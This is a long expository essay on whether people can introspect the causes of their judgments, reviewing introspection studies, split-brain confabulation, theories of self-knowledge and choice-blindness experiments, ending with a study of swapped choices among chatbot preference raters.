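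Both points are fair, so researchers have to choose between two flawed designs. If each person judges only one case, nobody can measure what influenced that person, but if each judges many, they can learn from their own earlier behaviour. Most of the studies MacCoun reviews used many cases.

White (1980) had people rate how much they would like each of 32 fictitious individuals, and calculated separately for each participant how much each kind of information had affected the ratings. Some participants reported on these influences right after each judgment. Others did so a week after finishing, when they had presumably forgotten how they had judged and had to rely on general beliefs. The immediate reports were more accurate for three of the traits. When White averaged across people as Nisbett and Bellows had, the difference disappeared, as the invented example would lead one to expect. But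 a week's delay affects more than introspection, because people also forget which individuals they rated highly and can no longer infer anything from their own ratings.

Wright and Rip (1981) asked 140 high-school students and their parents to rank 32 imaginary colleges that differed in five respects. Each person then rated how desirable each feature had been in his or her own ranking, and estimated the same for the other two family members. Reports about oneself were significantly more accurate than estimates about a relative, accounting for 40% more variance, though individuals differed widely. Parents provide a stricter comparison than strangers because they know their child's tastes. But the students may have been more accurate partly because they had seen their own rankings and their parents had not. A student who noticed that she had put the inexpensive colleges near the top, for example,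 could have inferred that cost mattered to her.

In a second experiment, Wright and Rip led some people to rely heavily on features that most people ignore. Those people described their own rankings less accurately than people who had relied on the usual features, as Nisbett and Wilson would predict. However, participants asked to concentrate on recalling their judgments accurately still did significantly better than observers. People seem to have used the common theory to explain their rankings, but also to have known more about them than they could have learned from that theory.

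Kraut and Lewis (1982) tried to measure the two contributions separately. They warned participants in advance that they would have to report what influenced their judgments. The reports correlated .42 with the real influences. When Kraut and Lewis statistically removed whatever the reports shared with naive observers' expectations, the correlation fell to .15, which was weak but reliable. So outsiders could match most of the participants' accuracy, but that doesn't mean most of it came from a shared theory. If a participant noticed that intelligence swayed her, and observers also expected this, the correction removes her correct observation too.

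MacCoun's own experiment gave the observers much more information. Students rated how much they would like 32 people, each described by sex, intelligence, attractiveness, political leaning, and whether they were outgoing. Some students then immediately reported how much each trait had influenced their ratings, and others did so a week later. Each observer was paired with a student who had reported immediately. The observer read the same descriptions in the same order, saw all the student's ratings, and listened to a tape of the session. On some tapes, the student thought aloud.

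MacCoun scored each person's accuracy by correlating the reported influence of the five traits with their actual influence on the ratings. The average was .35, which is better than chance but accounts for only about 12% of the variation. People who had made the judgments minutes earlier were scarcely more accurate than people who had made them a week earlier or strangers who had only followed along, and the differences between the three groups were not reliable.

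This suggests that people had an advantage in the other studies at least partly because they had seen their own answers. It is not strong evidence that they had no other advantage. MacCoun divided his 146 participants by sex and instructions as well as role, so the smallest groups had only five people, and each accuracy score depended on only five traits. The study could easily have missed a modest lead. Morris and colleagues returned to this kind of comparison in 2025.

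People were no better than outsiders at judging what affected their moods, even though they had experienced those moods themselves. Weiss and Brown asked women to record their mood every day for two months, along with the day of the week, the weather and other things that might affect it. At the end, the women said how much each had mattered. Their answers differed greatly from the weights the researchers calculated from the daily records, but were almost identical to outsiders' answers. The records could show only what correlated with the women's moods, so a woman who denied that Mondays depressed her might have been right if something else about her Mondays was to blame. Wilson, Laser and Stone (1982) avoided this difficulty by asking people what predicted their moods rather than what caused them, and got similar results. Two months of moods are hard to remember, though, whereas people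 in the other studies considered the colleges and fictitious individuals within a single session.

### What agreement can prove

The outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study had not read the job applicant's file and had formed no liking for the applicant, yet they made the same mistakes as the participants about what affected liking. The most likely explanation is that both groups drew on something they shared, though not necessarily a belief about causes. A participant asked how a car accident affected her view of someone's flexibility may have said how it should affect her view, and an outsider would have much the same idea of what should count.

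*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's data do not hold up after accounting for cues about what answer the experimenter expects. It also argues that treating the similarity between participants' and outsiders' answers as evidence against access confounds the test. If the wording of a question suggests a particular answer, outsiders will give that answer as readily as participants, and their agreement then reflects the wording.

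Where both are right, there are more possible explanations. MacCoun suggests that his observers may have consulted their own reactions to the descriptions. They were students at the same university as the people they were observing, and if attractive strangers appealed to them too, they could guess correctly that attractiveness had mattered without any theory about it. (This would not explain the shared mistakes about liking. An outsider who imagined her own reaction accurately would have been right.)

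People may also share a theory and judge by it. Nisbett and Wilson accept something close to this for clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, who can say with at least some accuracy how much weight they give to a test score or an earnings ratio. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this accuracy to the experts' training, which taught them what weight each indicator deserves. A clinician could recite the rule before she had seen any patients, so her ability to recite it afterwards is not evidence of introspection. But if she does follow the rule, her account of how she reached the diagnosis is still correct.

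Beauvois and Cambon found signs of the same thing when they repeated part of the applicant study with 96 business students. They varied the academic record, the coffee and the accident. Half the students had to form an overall impression of the applicant as a personnel director would, and half had to memorise as many details as they could. After studying the file, both groups rated how nice, intelligent and flexible she was, and how sensitive to other people's problems.

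Across the twelve combinations of fact and judgment, reported and real effects correlated only .25 among the students who had formed an impression, but .97 among those who had memorised the file. The two groups' reports were similar, correlating .85, but their judgments differed. Students forming an impression had found the applicant nicer when she spilled her coffee, an effect that few people would expect, and the memorisers had not. The similarity of the reports counts against the explanation that the memorisers still had the facts in mind and could see how they were using them. Beauvois and Cambon conclude that the memorisers, having drawn no conclusions about the applicant as they read, worked out their ratings afterwards from common beliefs about what such facts mean, so those same beliefs explained the ratings correctly.

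The students who had formed an impression can serve as outsiders because they had not made the memorisers' judgments. Yet their reports about themselves correlated .85 with the real effects on the memorisers, and so described other people's judgments quite well. Like Nisbett and Bellows, Beauvois and Cambon compared group averages, so their results don't show how well any single student understood her own ratings.

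In cases like this, a theory is both common and true because people use it when they judge. If a participant rated the applicant as intelligent because she believed that good marks show intelligence, an outsider who shares that belief will correctly name the cause of her rating without having seen her make it. She may have been fully aware of reasoning from the marks, or she may have worked it out afterwards as the outsider did. She would give the same answer either way, so we cannot tell which happened from the correlation of .99 for intelligence.

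## Split-brain patients and the theory that we interpret ourselves

One way to separate memory from reconstruction is to find people who could not have known why they did something and see whether they explain it anyway. Researchers have come close to doing this with split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain.

The corpus callosum is a thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins corresponding areas of the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons began cutting it in the early 1940s to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading between hemispheres. The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* reports that recovered patients moved, talked and scored on intelligence tests as they had before, and noticed no gap in what they saw. The brain researcher Roger Sperry wondered what such a large structure was for if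 people could lose it with so little effect. *A little history goes a long way* recounts that he began with cats and monkeys. He cut the connections between their hemispheres and the crossing of their optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. He could then teach an animal a task with one eye covered, and switch the cover to test the other hemisphere.

Surgeons leave the optic crossing intact in human patients, so each eye still sends signals to both hemispheres. But what a person sees to the left of the point he is looking at goes to the right hemisphere, and what he sees to the right of it goes to the left hemisphere. An experimenter can ask a patient to stare at a dot and then flash a picture to the left of it, too briefly for him to move his eyes. In a healthy brain the information would then cross the corpus callosum, but in a split-brain patient most of it stays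 in the right hemisphere. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere, and each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand.

In the early experiments, patients said they had seen nothing when a picture appeared on the left, but could pick out the matching object with the left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a recording of a patient called Joe, who saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand. His comments showed that he had no idea why he drew it.

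### The shovel and the chicken shed

Michael Gazzaniga, who had worked with Sperry on the first patients, and Joseph LeDoux described the most famous case in their 1978 book *The Integrated Mind*. They showed a teenage boy, P.S., two pictures at once, a snow scene on the left and a chicken claw on the right. He then pointed to the cards, from a set in plain view, that went with what he had seen. He used his left hand to choose a shovel, which went with the snow, and his right hand to choose a chicken. When they asked him why, he said it was simple, because the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, a 2014 review, retells this answer. Gazzaniga and LeDoux reported answers of this kind on trial after trial.

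The experimenters knew why P.S. had pointed to the shovel, because they had chosen the picture that led him to it. They also knew why he could not say so, since a surgeon had cut the main path from the picture to his speech. Nobody knows this much about an ordinary choice of a flat or a job. Even Nisbett and Wilson could not say which of their shoppers had been affected by an item's position.

P.S. could see both cards and both of his hands, so he was in almost the same position as a stranger who had seen only the claw and watched him point to the shovel. Asked to explain that choice, the stranger might well have mentioned the chicken shed too. In the same answer, P.S. explained the chicken correctly, and he seems to have been equally sure of both explanations. A listener could not have told from how he spoke whether he remembered matching the chicken to the claw or had worked out that explanation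 as well.

He may instead have been offering a justification for the shovel, and a fairly good one. Gazzaniga and LeDoux had asked him to find cards that went with a picture, and his remark about the shed connects the shovel with the chicken claw. Taken literally, the remark is about shovels and sheds rather than what went on in his mind.

The philosopher Uwe Peters discusses a case that is harder to understand in this way. An experimenter flashed Joe's right hemisphere an instruction to walk. Joe set off and explained that he wanted to go to the house to get a Coke. This was a claim about his own intention, and it may have been partly true. Once he was on his feet, he may have formed the intention to get a Coke. If so, he was right about what he now meant to do and wrong only about what had made him get up.

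### From a few patients to everyone

Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that keeps producing explanations of what a person does and feels. He thinks everyone has one. Cutting nerve fibres is unlikely to create a new ability, so P.S. must have been able to explain himself in this way before his operation. Since much of what a healthy brain does never becomes conscious, healthy people must often be explaining actions whose causes they cannot observe.

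The shovel case involves one patient, and De Haan and colleagues describe decades of wider research on a relatively small group of patients who differ from one another. Surgeons cut only the corpus callosum in some of them, and also cut smaller bundles between the hemispheres in others. All had severe epilepsy before the operation, and researchers tested many of them years after it. A patient whose left hand keeps doing things he didn't expect may get unusually good at explaining them. Still, it is hard to believe that the operation gave P.S. the ability to make up an explanation, since healthy people plainly have that ability too.

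How often healthy people make up explanations for their own actions is a separate question. Everyone has a blind spot in each eye, where the optic nerve leaves it. The brain fills in this gap from the surroundings without people noticing, but it doesn't fill in the rest of the scene this way, because the eye detects light there. Likewise, P.S. may have made up an explanation only because the operation had cut him off from the real one. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* associates the left hemisphere's explanations with uncertainty and ambiguity, which is a narrower claim than that people always explain themselves this way.

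The 1977 experiments provide some of the missing evidence. The students who said "Tide" because of a word pair had intact brains, yet they explained their answer by referring to their mothers' laundry. So healthy people do sometimes resemble P.S., but the split-brain cases do not help estimate how often this happens.

### How divided the patients are

Gazzaniga's account assumes that the left hemisphere had to explain something the right hemisphere had done, which recent work has made less certain. According to Jarrett (2017), the original evidence that split brains lead to split minds was mostly descriptive. Yair Pinto and colleagues therefore tested two patients systematically over several years, after scans had confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. *Split brain* (2017) reports that neither patient could compare pictures in opposite halves of the visual field, as the textbook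 account would predict. But both knew when something had appeared anywhere in view and could identify it better than chance, whether they answered with either hand or in words.

*The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017), a review from the same group, argues that a split-brain patient is a single conscious agent whose perception is split. Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz disagreed. They suggested that the hemispheres could be passing each other cues, for instance through eye or face movements too small for anyone else to notice. Joe once used visible cues in a similar way. When a researcher flashed a digit on his left, he guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right.

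The review by de Haan and colleagues has twelve authors, including Pinto and Volz, so it is a good guide to what the two sides accept. They agree that every patient tested so far can detect and locate things anywhere in view. The early patients who said they saw "nothing" may therefore have meant that they could not identify or name what they saw. The two sides disagree about how patients can detect and locate things across the whole field of view. Besides cueing, the possible explanations are connections deep in the brain that surgeons leave intact, and some control by each hemisphere over the arm on its own side. De Haan and colleagues conclude that there is insufficient evidence to say whether these patients have one consciousness or two.

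Later work has not settled the question. In *Visual integration across fixation*, a 2023 study, a patient called DDC judged whether two shapes were the same. When the shapes were on opposite sides of his visual field, he did no better than chance but was very confident. In a second experiment he had to approach the task deliberately, and information then did seem to pass between the hemispheres. *Hemispheric disparity theory*, a theoretical paper from 2026, still argues for two conscious experiences, one overlaid on the other so that they only appear unified. In 2017 Pinto was planning to test more patients, but the number of split-brain patients was rapidly decreasing, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017).

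If P.S. was a single agent, his remark about the chicken shed would still not have been based on the snow. One of Pinto's patients was far better at matching pictures to words when the pictures appeared on the right, however he answered. P.S. may similarly have been aware of something on the left without being able to put it into words. He would then have been explaining his own choice without some of the information that had led to it, rather than explaining what a second mind had done. That would make him more like an ordinary person who has forgotten why she did something, though it would be harder to be sure how much he knew.

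De Haan and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a patient freely chooses one of four options and signals the choice by imagining a particular activity, while a scanner reads the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres were independent agents with no favourite option, their choices would match only about a quarter of the time. If the choices differed, researchers could ask the patient what he had chosen and why, and know which hemisphere's choice he was explaining.

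### Reading one's own mind like someone else's

Gazzaniga's interpreter produces people's explanations of their own actions. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that people must interpret themselves even to find out what they believe, want or have decided. His *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge* (2011) rejects the traditional assumption that people know their own thoughts with special certainty and in a way that no one else can know them. He calls his alternative the interpretive sensory-access theory. *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge* (Rimkevičius, 2020) summarises it as the view that people come to know their own minds with the same capacities they use to know other minds.

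Psychologists call these capacities mindreading. When Ana's friend sees her checking train times, he works out that she plans to commute. Carruthers holds that a single faculty does this for other people and for oneself, and that it evolved for dealing with others. The faculty uses only sensory information. For other people, this is what they say, what they do and the situation they are in. Ana has the same kinds of information about herself, and she can also sense the feelings in her body, her mental images and her inner speech, the sentences that run through her head.

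On Carruthers's theory, she cannot sense her decisions. Suppose she is standing in the small flat and the words "I'll take it" go through her mind. She is aware of them much as if someone had said them aloud. But they might express a decision, a passing fancy or a rehearsal of what she could tell the agent, and she has to work out which. She has been looking for weeks and is reaching for a pen, so she takes them as a decision. She doesn't notice herself interpreting the words, just as people who hear a friend mention going to the bank don't notice ruling out the riverbank.

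The result feels like direct access partly because it comes quickly. Carruthers adds another reason. He thinks mindreading relies on a simplified picture of the mind, in which anyone who thinks she has made a decision has made it. This is useful when listening to other people, because we only have to consider whether they are being honest, not whether they have misread themselves. But when Ana applies the same picture to herself, it gives her no reason to suspect she could be wrong. If her inner speech or behaviour is misleading, she will reach a false conclusion about herself that feels the same as a true one.

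The theory resembles Bem's self-perception theory, but Carruthers thinks that people always infer their attitudes, even when internal cues are strong, and that these cues are part of the evidence. Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know what they are planning, but Carruthers thinks that people have to infer this too.

Ana has heard her own inner speech and her friend has not, so on Carruthers's theory she has more to interpret and may explain herself better than he could. The theory is therefore consistent with the finding that the students described their college rankings better than their relatives could. It would count against the theory if people explained themselves better than their sensory evidence allowed, but that is much harder to measure.

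### A mechanism for reading one's own states

Other theorists think that people have a separate mechanism for detecting their own mental states. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich describe one in *Mindreading* (2003). If Ana believes that the station is close, the mechanism takes this belief and produces a second one, that she believes the station is close. It needs no evidence about what she has said or done. In *Simulating Minds* (2006), Alvin Goldman compares introspection to perception. A person who attends to a current mental state can recognise it as a desire, for example, somewhat as she would recognise a colour.

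These theories leave a good deal of room for interpretation. The mechanism Nichols and Stich propose detects a person's beliefs and desires, but not what caused them or what they caused. They think people work that out using the same general knowledge of minds that they apply to others. If Ana says, "I took the flat because I wanted a short commute," she might have detected the desire, but she would have to infer that it led her to take the flat. Nichols and Stich can therefore accept most of what Nisbett and Wilson found about causes, while insisting that people often know directly what they want and believe.

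The two sides disagree about when people will make mistakes about themselves. Carruthers expects mistakes wherever the available cues are misleading, even about a desire or decision the person has at that moment. He expects them to be the same kind of mistakes people make about others. Nichols and Stich expect misleading cues to do little harm as long as the state is present and the mechanism is working. They expect mistakes when people explain causes, when they have forgotten an earlier state, or when the mechanism can't reach the state at all. Goldman also limits introspection to current states and allows that people otherwise rely on inference.

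The case of P.S. does not help us choose between these theories. Carruthers would expect him to explain his choice of the shovel wrongly, because the cues available to him suggested the chicken shed. Nichols and Stich would expect the same mistake, because whatever state led him to choose the shovel may have been inaccessible to any mechanism that fed his speech.

A better test would give people a misleading cue about an attitude they currently have. In 1980 Gary Wells and Richard Petty asked students to nod or shake their heads while listening to a radio broadcast, supposedly to test the headphones. Those who nodded said they agreed more with an editorial in the broadcast. Carruthers can say that they took their own nodding as a sign of agreement. But nodding may have made the editorial more persuasive, in which case they had changed their minds and reported their new opinion correctly.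 To tell which happened, the experimenters would have needed to measure the students' opinions without asking them.

### Whether confabulation reveals the normal route

As Peters reconstructs Carruthers's argument, Joe had the impression that he was observing his own intention when he was not, and for all anyone knows the rest of us are in the same position. The feeling of direct access to our intentions is therefore no evidence that we have such access. Without other evidence for it, Carruthers thinks we should prefer his theory because it needs only the mindreading faculty, which everyone agrees people have. He does not claim that a few cases of confabulation prove the theory.

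This argument depends on confabulation feeling the same as knowing. Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, object that nobody had asked confabulators whether they thought they were introspecting, and that many of them sound unsure. The volunteer who attributed his tolerance of electric shocks to building radios began his answer with "Gee, I don't really know". People who have acted on a hypnotic suggestion also typically start by saying that they don't know why. In one film, Gazzaniga shows Joe a saw on the left and a hammer on the right. Joe draws a saw with his left hand and, when asked why, says "I dunno". Fiala and Nichols take this hesitation as a sign that confabulating involves a different process from reporting a current thought.

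The hesitation weakens Carruthers's argument, and an answer that begins with "I dunno" may be an open guess rather than a confabulation. But P.S. said that his choice was simple, and DDC was confident while guessing, though he was guessing about shapes rather than reasons. A difference in confidence also doesn't require two mechanisms. People are sure that a man who slams a door is angry and unsure whether a man who goes quiet is, but they read both men's minds in the same way. Fiala and Nichols acknowledge that their cases are anecdotes and that researchers need to run careful studies.

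Even if confabulation always felt like introspection, it would not follow that people normally interpret themselves. Someone who remembers most of a conversation and unknowingly fills in a few lines has still remembered most of it. Carruthers can fairly ask anyone who proposes two routes to self-knowledge to say when people use each, since otherwise the theory could fit any result. Nichols and Stich answer that people interpret themselves when they explain causes and when the mechanism has no state to detect. They still have to explain why people in the second situation so often fail to notice that they have switched to interpretation.

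Defenders of a separate route also point to cases with hardly any cues. The philosopher Georges Rey asks how people could be so reliable about their own thoughts when they are sitting and meditating, with no behaviour or surroundings to interpret. He proposes that thoughts carry something like tags that mark them as beliefs, desires and so on. In a reply on the website of the National Humanities Center (2011), Carruthers says there is no evidence that people are very reliable in such cases. He also argues that the tags do not fit well with research on source monitoring, which is how people tell, for example, whether they saw something or only imagined it. People often get this wrong, and they seem to judge partly by how vivid the memory is, which would be odd if the memory came with a tag.

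Carruthers is right that nobody has checked. But someone lying in a dark room who reports that she has just decided to resign usually does resign, and her only evidence was her inner speech and feelings. Carruthers has to say that this evidence was enough. It may well have been, but that would mean people can interpret themselves very accurately, and then his theory gives no reason to think that most self-explanations are false.

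Another way to look for a separate mechanism is to find people who have damage to it. They should have trouble reporting their own states but not other people's. Roche, in *A Difficulty for Testing the Inner Sense Theory of Introspection*, argues that this test may fail even if the mechanism exists, because such people could still interpret themselves by the method that produces confabulation. A patient who had lost the mechanism might still tell his doctor what he wanted and why, and be right much of the time.

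## Swapped photographs and choices people never made

P.S. could not say why he chose the shovel, but he did choose it. In 2005, psychologists at Lund University in Sweden published an experiment in which healthy people explained choices they had not made. Lund University Cognitive Science's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) describes the method as a way to "get between" a person's decision and the outcome the person then sees.

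The Lund group showed people the option they had turned down and asked why they had chosen it. With this method, the researchers didn't need to know the real reasons for anyone's preference. To show that the shoppers were wrong about the stockings, Nisbett and Wilson had to establish what had influenced them, which critics could dispute.

### The card trick

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested 120 people. The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter put the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and, on some trials, explained the choice while looking at it.

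Each participant judged 15 pairs and explained six of the choices. For three of those six, the experimenter had hidden a second card showing the other face behind each photograph, and slid the hidden card across instead. Participants knew they would have to explain some choices, but not which ones, and they did not know about the swaps.

Participants objected at once to only 13% of the swaps. Including the swaps they said in a later interview that they had noticed, the total was no more than 26%. The rest of the time, they explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. One participant who had picked a dark-haired woman was shown a blonde instead and claimed to have chosen her because they loved blondes.

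Missing a swap is by itself weak evidence about whether people know their reasons, because strangers' faces are hard to remember. A participant may forget within seconds which of two women he pointed to, yet have known exactly what he liked about her as he pointed. The explanations people gave for the swapped faces are more revealing.

### Reasons for the wrong face

If people normally explain a choice by remembering how they made it, their explanations of swapped choices should sound different, perhaps vaguer, less warm or less certain, because there is no decision to remember. Johansson and his colleagues expected huge differences. In the 2005 experiment, they asked raters who did not know which explanations were which to score each one for emotion, detail and certainty. Explanations of real and swapped choices scored about the same.

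Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) repeated the comparison more thoroughly in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. Eighty new participants each explained six choices, three of them swapped, and detected 27.5% of the swaps. After excluding these and some unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. The experimenter simply asked for reasons in about half of these cases, and the answers averaged 20 words. In the others he nodded and prompted for up to a minute, and the answers averaged 97 words.

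The researchers counted words such as "perhaps" and "probably", pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives and pronouns, and checked for several signs that other studies had linked to lying. They found two differences, both only in the long explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words in explanations of real choices and 7.8% in explanations of swapped ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 recordings. The researchers had made more than thirty kinds of measurement, most of them on both long and short explanations, so two or three differences of this size would be expected by chance. The method was still sensitive enough to find more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations.

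This result matters more than the missed swaps because it bears on choices that nobody tampered with. Nisbett and Wilson's claim about correct explanations is hard to test because researchers rarely have explanations they know to be invented to compare with ordinary ones. The card trick provides them. If people's explanations of their real choices look just like the ones they must have put together while holding the wrong photograph, they may put together both kinds in the same way.

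But similar transcripts can come from different processes. One participant may remember that a woman's eyes struck her, while another praises the eyes because she sees them on the card in her hand. Counting words is also a weak way to detect even deliberate lies. Johansson and colleagues note that carefully tuned software tells lies from honest statements with only about 60–65% accuracy, so word counts could easily miss the difference between remembering a reason and sincerely inventing one. The comparison does show that listeners should not take fluency or detail as a sign that an explanation is faithful.

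Participants might also have been giving their original reasons in both cases, without paying much attention to the photograph in front of them. Johansson and colleagues call this interpretation strained, because the explanations often matched the swapped face well and sometimes mentioned features that only that face had.

### Jam, tea and moral opinions

The Lund group next set up a tasting stall in a supermarket. Shoppers tried two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The experimenters then secretly switched the contents of the containers before the shoppers took a second sample and explained their choice. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the choice was between spicy cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or between a mango tea and one that smelled of liquorice, they noticed at most a fifth of the switches straight away and fewer than half in all.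 Poor memory for faces is a less plausible explanation here, although shoppers who notice a different taste may well doubt their own memory before they suspect a switch.

James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected in 2006 that few people care deeply which of two strangers is prettier, and said that a similar result for moral decisions would answer them convincingly. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg published a study in which a survey form secretly reversed some of people's answers to moral questions. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people immediately detected 33% to 50% of the reversals, and that participants defended the opposite of the position they had taken. That partly answers the objection, but people noticed the reversals two and a half to four times as often as the swapped faces.

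People catch still more swaps when they know the options well or the answers concern their own lives. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of the swaps. In another, adults answered questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, and detected almost every altered answer. The 13% figure is therefore a poor guide to how people would react to a swapped job offer or flat.

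### Noticing without saying so

Moore and Haggard also suspected that some participants had noticed the swaps and didn't want to tell the experimenter. The Lund group replied that many of the nearly 500 people they had tested by then had been utterly surprised to learn of the swaps. In 2005, they had also asked participants who reported no swaps whether they would have noticed one, and 84% said yes. They thought it would be very odd to say this after noticing a swap and keeping quiet. Jarrett reports that Johansson, too, relied on the interviews to rule out the possibility that people had been afraid to speak up.

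Neither reply is decisive. Someone who keeps quiet out of politeness may also act surprised for the same reason, and someone who did notice can truthfully say she would notice.

Grassi and colleagues looked for covert detection more directly. In their first experiment, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer and picked the one in each pair that they thought had been rated higher in a photography contest. For eight of the pairs, the screen then showed the photograph they had not picked. Participants looked at it for five seconds and then explained why they had chosen it, while an eye tracker recorded their pupil size. At the end, the experimenters asked whether participants had noticed anything special. They then revealed the swaps and handed out a sheet showing all 30 pairs, on which participants marked the ones they thought had been swapped.

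Participants objected aloud to 185 of the 328 swaps, or 56%, far more than in 2005 but typical of computer versions of the experiment. They later correctly marked 277 of the swaps on the sheet, or 84%, including 115 of the 138 they had shown no sign of noticing during the task. On average, each person wrongly marked fewer than one of the 22 pairs that had not been swapped, so they were not just marking pairs at random.

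Ten people never objected to a swap, yet they identified about as many swaps on the sheet as everyone else. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight said they had come up with reasons for the picture on the screen. One participant was visibly surprised by the first two swaps, saying things like "Huh? I did not choose that", but then explained the choice anyway.

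Earlier experimenters would have counted these people as choice-blind. But if their later account is accurate, they knew they had not chosen the picture and were offering a justification, not confabulating. Nobody could have told this from a transcript of what they said. Some of the 163 explanations in the 2006 comparison may have come from people doing the same thing. If so, the resemblance between those explanations and ordinary ones partly shows how easily people can produce reasons on request.

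Others kept quiet because they were unsure. One participant told the experimenter on the sixth swap that they had sometimes thought they had chosen the other picture but had not been certain until then. Several others thought they had pressed the wrong key or that something had gone wrong with the experiment. Of the 41 participants, 23 objected to some swaps but not all, and they became more likely to object as the experiment went on.

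The pupil measurements are harder to interpret. Pupils widen when people are surprised. Participants' pupils were larger after swaps than after ordinary trials, and they widened about as much when people said nothing as when they objected. Grassi and colleagues take this as further evidence that people noticed. However, in a 2023 study, Philip Pärnamets, Johansson, Hall and others also found wider pupils after swaps that people didn't report, and they attributed this to extra mental effort without awareness.

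Pupils can react to something a person has not consciously registered, so these measurements alone cannot show which of the two views is right. In a second experiment by Grassi and colleagues, people's pupils widened even after swaps they neither mentioned at the time nor marked later. They may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, or never noticed them at all. Either way, the original choice had left enough of a trace to make the wrong picture unexpected.

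### What people can work out afterwards

Participants can mark a swap on the sheet without having noticed it when it happened. Suppose a participant picks a photograph of a lighthouse over one of a harbour, then explains why she chose the harbour without realising anything is wrong. Later the experimenter tells her about the swaps and shows her the pair again. She remembers liking the lighthouse but talking about the boats, so she works out that this pair must have been swapped. Her mark shows only that she still remembered her choice. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that inferences of this sort probably influenced the answers.

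People's claims to have noticed are even less reliable once they know about the swaps, because few like to admit they were fooled. All 41 participants said afterwards that they had noticed. In the second experiment, only 11 of 20 people mentioned the swaps before the experimenters revealed them, but all 22 who answered afterwards said they had noticed. Some may have thought the swaps were part of the task and not worth mentioning. Hindsight probably also accounts for some of the increase.

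Before the experimenters revealed anything, 30 of the 41 people in the first experiment mentioned that the pictures had changed, including some who had never objected during the task. This is the best evidence that people noticed the swaps, because they could not have got the idea from the debriefing. Their answers do not show which swaps they had noticed, though, or how soon. With eight swaps in 30 trials, someone could miss the first three and then catch on. Only 10 people objected to the first swap, while 31 marked it on the sheet, but with such an early swap it is especially hard to tell whether people noticed it at the time or worked it out later.

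The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as the original had, and tested 23 people. They objected to 110 of 184 swaps, or 60%, much as in the first experiment. But they later marked only 80 of the 184 as swapped, or 43%. Of the 68 swaps they had clearly let pass, they marked 20. They also wrongly marked about 9% of the unswapped pairs, and at that rate about six of the 20 would be correct by chance.

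People must have silently noticed many of the other 48 swaps, since they failed to mark on the sheet almost half of the swaps they had objected to aloud. As a rough estimate, suppose that people mark 53% of the swaps they notice, whether or not they speak up, and 9% of those they don't notice. Then 20 marks would mean that they noticed about 32 of the 68 swaps. The true number could be higher, since people probably remember an objection they voiced better than a doubt they kept to themselves. It could also be lower, because people can later work out that there was a swap they missed.

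Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that participants covertly detected about two-thirds of the swaps they did not report. Participants later marked 83% of the unreported swaps of photographs but only 29% of those of faces. The classic experiments used faces. They also had an experimenter hand over a physical card, whereas someone who sees the wrong picture on a screen can easily blame the computer. A person who has just been handed a card may briefly sense that something is off and conclude that her memory is at fault. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to such experiments. They have shown that covert detection happens and that it happened often in their own version, but they have not shown how often it happened in 2005.

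### Trust, warnings and weak memories

People's trust in the experimenter also affects how many mismatches they report. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, gave participants hints that the experimenter was competent or incompetent. Participants reported more of the mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. They may have noticed the mismatches anyway and found it easier to correct someone who was obviously making mistakes. They may also have trusted their own memory more because they trusted the experimenter less. Either way, the number of objections depends on more than how well people know what they chose.

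However, politeness cannot explain every missed swap, since people asked to look for swaps have no reason to keep quiet about one. In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) found that people still missed false feedback about their choices after being told to look for it.

Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, also warned their 30 participants that the feedback could be wrong. The participants watched a face and a spiral overlaid on the same screen and chose which to focus on. A computer program used recordings of their brain activity to work out which one they had picked. The screen then showed them the object they had supposedly chosen, deliberately showing the wrong one on a quarter of the trials, and they reported their choice and how sure they were of it. Those who accepted the false feedback were more confident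 on average than those who correctly rejected it. Participants mostly accepted false feedback when the brain signal for their original choice was weak or unsteady.

Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine what they know of their decision with outside information about it, and rely more on the outside information when their own knowledge is faint. That would fit the higher detection rates for familiar chocolate and for people's own misdeeds. But the program was right only about 78% of the time on practice trials, when the experimenters had told people where to look. Whenever it identified a choice wrongly, the "false" feedback was true, and a participant who confidently agreed with it was right. Such errors were probably most common when the signal was weak, so they may account for some of the confident confabulations.

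### Reasons that fit the original choice

Companies that build chatbots pay people to compare pairs of answers and then use the ratings to train their systems. Wu ran a version of the swap experiment on this work, with 50 people whom Wu had recruited online. Each compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of the choices, the next page showed the other answer under a heading that called it the one they had selected, and asked them to type their reasons. (Wu also tried misleading language models about their own choices.)

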